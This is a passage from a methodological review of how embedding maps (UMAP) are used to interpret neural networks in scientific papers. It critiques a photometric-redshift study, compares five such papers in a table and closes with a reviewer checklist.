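*Optimizing Deep Learning Photometric Redshifts for the Roman Space Telescope with HST/CANDELS* compares maps from two networks with the same type of image encoder but different training. The first learned only to match altered copies of the same galaxy image. The second, called PITA, also learned to predict each galaxy's colours and brightness and, where known, its redshift. The team fitted a separate UMAP map to each network's vectors, using cosine distance, 50 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.2. The labelled galaxies on each map included the training set.

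The first network's map was well ordered by brightness and size but mixed red and blue galaxies, and redshift was disordered beyond about 0.3. All these properties varied smoothly across PITA's map. Because the encoders were alike, the extra training tasks most likely explain the difference. However, the team also chose PITA from 20 trained networks by its redshift error, which favours a smooth redshift map.

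Colour, brightness and redshift were all targets for PITA, so its map mainly confirms that the training worked. The first map was more useful in practice. It revealed that the network was neglecting colour, which led the team to design PITA, and they then measured whether the new design helped. These are the shares of test galaxies brighter than magnitude 25 with badly wrong redshifts:

| Method | Badly wrong redshifts |
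|---|---|
| Small network given only brightness in four filters | 14.8% |
| First network, after further training on redshifts | 14.6% |
| Image network trained only on redshifts | 12.3% |
| PITA | 12.3% |

The improvement is real but much smaller than the contrast between the maps suggests. The small network avoided a bad error for about 85 per cent of the galaxies without seeing any images, so a map of the four brightness values alone would probably show a redshift gradient too.

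The team also compared nearest neighbours in the full vectors for four test galaxies. Neighbours in PITA's layer generally had more similar redshifts than neighbours in brightness and colour. But the team chose galaxies for which PITA was right and the small network was badly wrong, so the comparison was bound to favour PITA. Repeating it for all 3,094 test galaxies would give a nearest-neighbour score with a raw-data control, and would avoid relying on two separately fitted maps, whose shapes are not comparable.

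On PITA's map, colour does not change steadily in one direction. The team sensibly checked three-dimensional maps, which looked more regular, and so they attribute the irregularity to the flat projection. They call the maps a "qualitative means" of seeing what the network encodes, and they base their recommendation of PITA on both the maps and the measured errors.

### The five cases compared

| Paper | Main colours | How the colours relate to the network | Most useful evidence besides the map | Strongest claim the evidence supports |
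|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural network impurity solver for real-frequency dynamical mean-field theory* | A(0), filling | Calculable from the target, and largely present in the inputs | Accurate spectra inside the full cycle | The layers group mostly training samples by properties of the target |
| Galceran and colleagues | Predicted age and metallicity | Calculated from the mapped vectors | Errors on test data, and tests that replace parts of the input | The network is accurate on simulated data, with no region of consistent error on the map |
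| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues | Uncertainty, types of false detection | Uncertainty comes from the network, but the types were not training labels | Evaluation on detections from objects that people inspected | The layer may separate types of false detection that share one label |
| Alfonzo and colleagues | Mass, star formation, bulge, dust | The first two are targets, and the others are related to them or to colour | Models trained on one-filter and smaller images | The vectors follow the targets and related properties, with colour contributing much of the information |
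| *Optimizing Deep Learning Photometric Redshifts for the Roman Space Telescope with HST/CANDELS* | Redshift, colour, brightness | Targets for PITA but not for the first network | Redshift errors for several kinds of training | Adding colour and redshift to the training organises the layer by them and modestly improves predictions |

### A checklist for reviewers

1. Work out whether the colour could be calculated from the inputs, the target or the network's own output. If it could, ask for an overlay that could have failed.
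2. Check that the points are held-out inputs, and that near-duplicates, such as successive cycles of one calculation, are all in either the training set or the held-out set.
3. Look for the layer, the method of making one vector per input, the scaling, the distance and the projection settings. Ask how the authors chose them, and whether they looked at the colours first.
4. Ask for a score calculated from the full vectors, alongside the same score for the raw inputs and for several untrained networks.
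5. Name the most likely rival property and ask for the map or score with that property held fixed.
6. See whether the authors have already trained other versions of the network, such as one without fine-tuning or one that performed badly. Mapping these versions costs little and may be the best control available.
7. If the conclusion depends on gaps between clusters, or on a property being absent from the map, ask for a check in the full layer.
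8. If the authors write that the network "uses" or "understands" a quantity, ask for an intervention that measures the output.
9. If they present the map only as an illustration beside measured accuracy, judge the main claim by the accuracy, and ask them to word the conclusion about the map accordingly.
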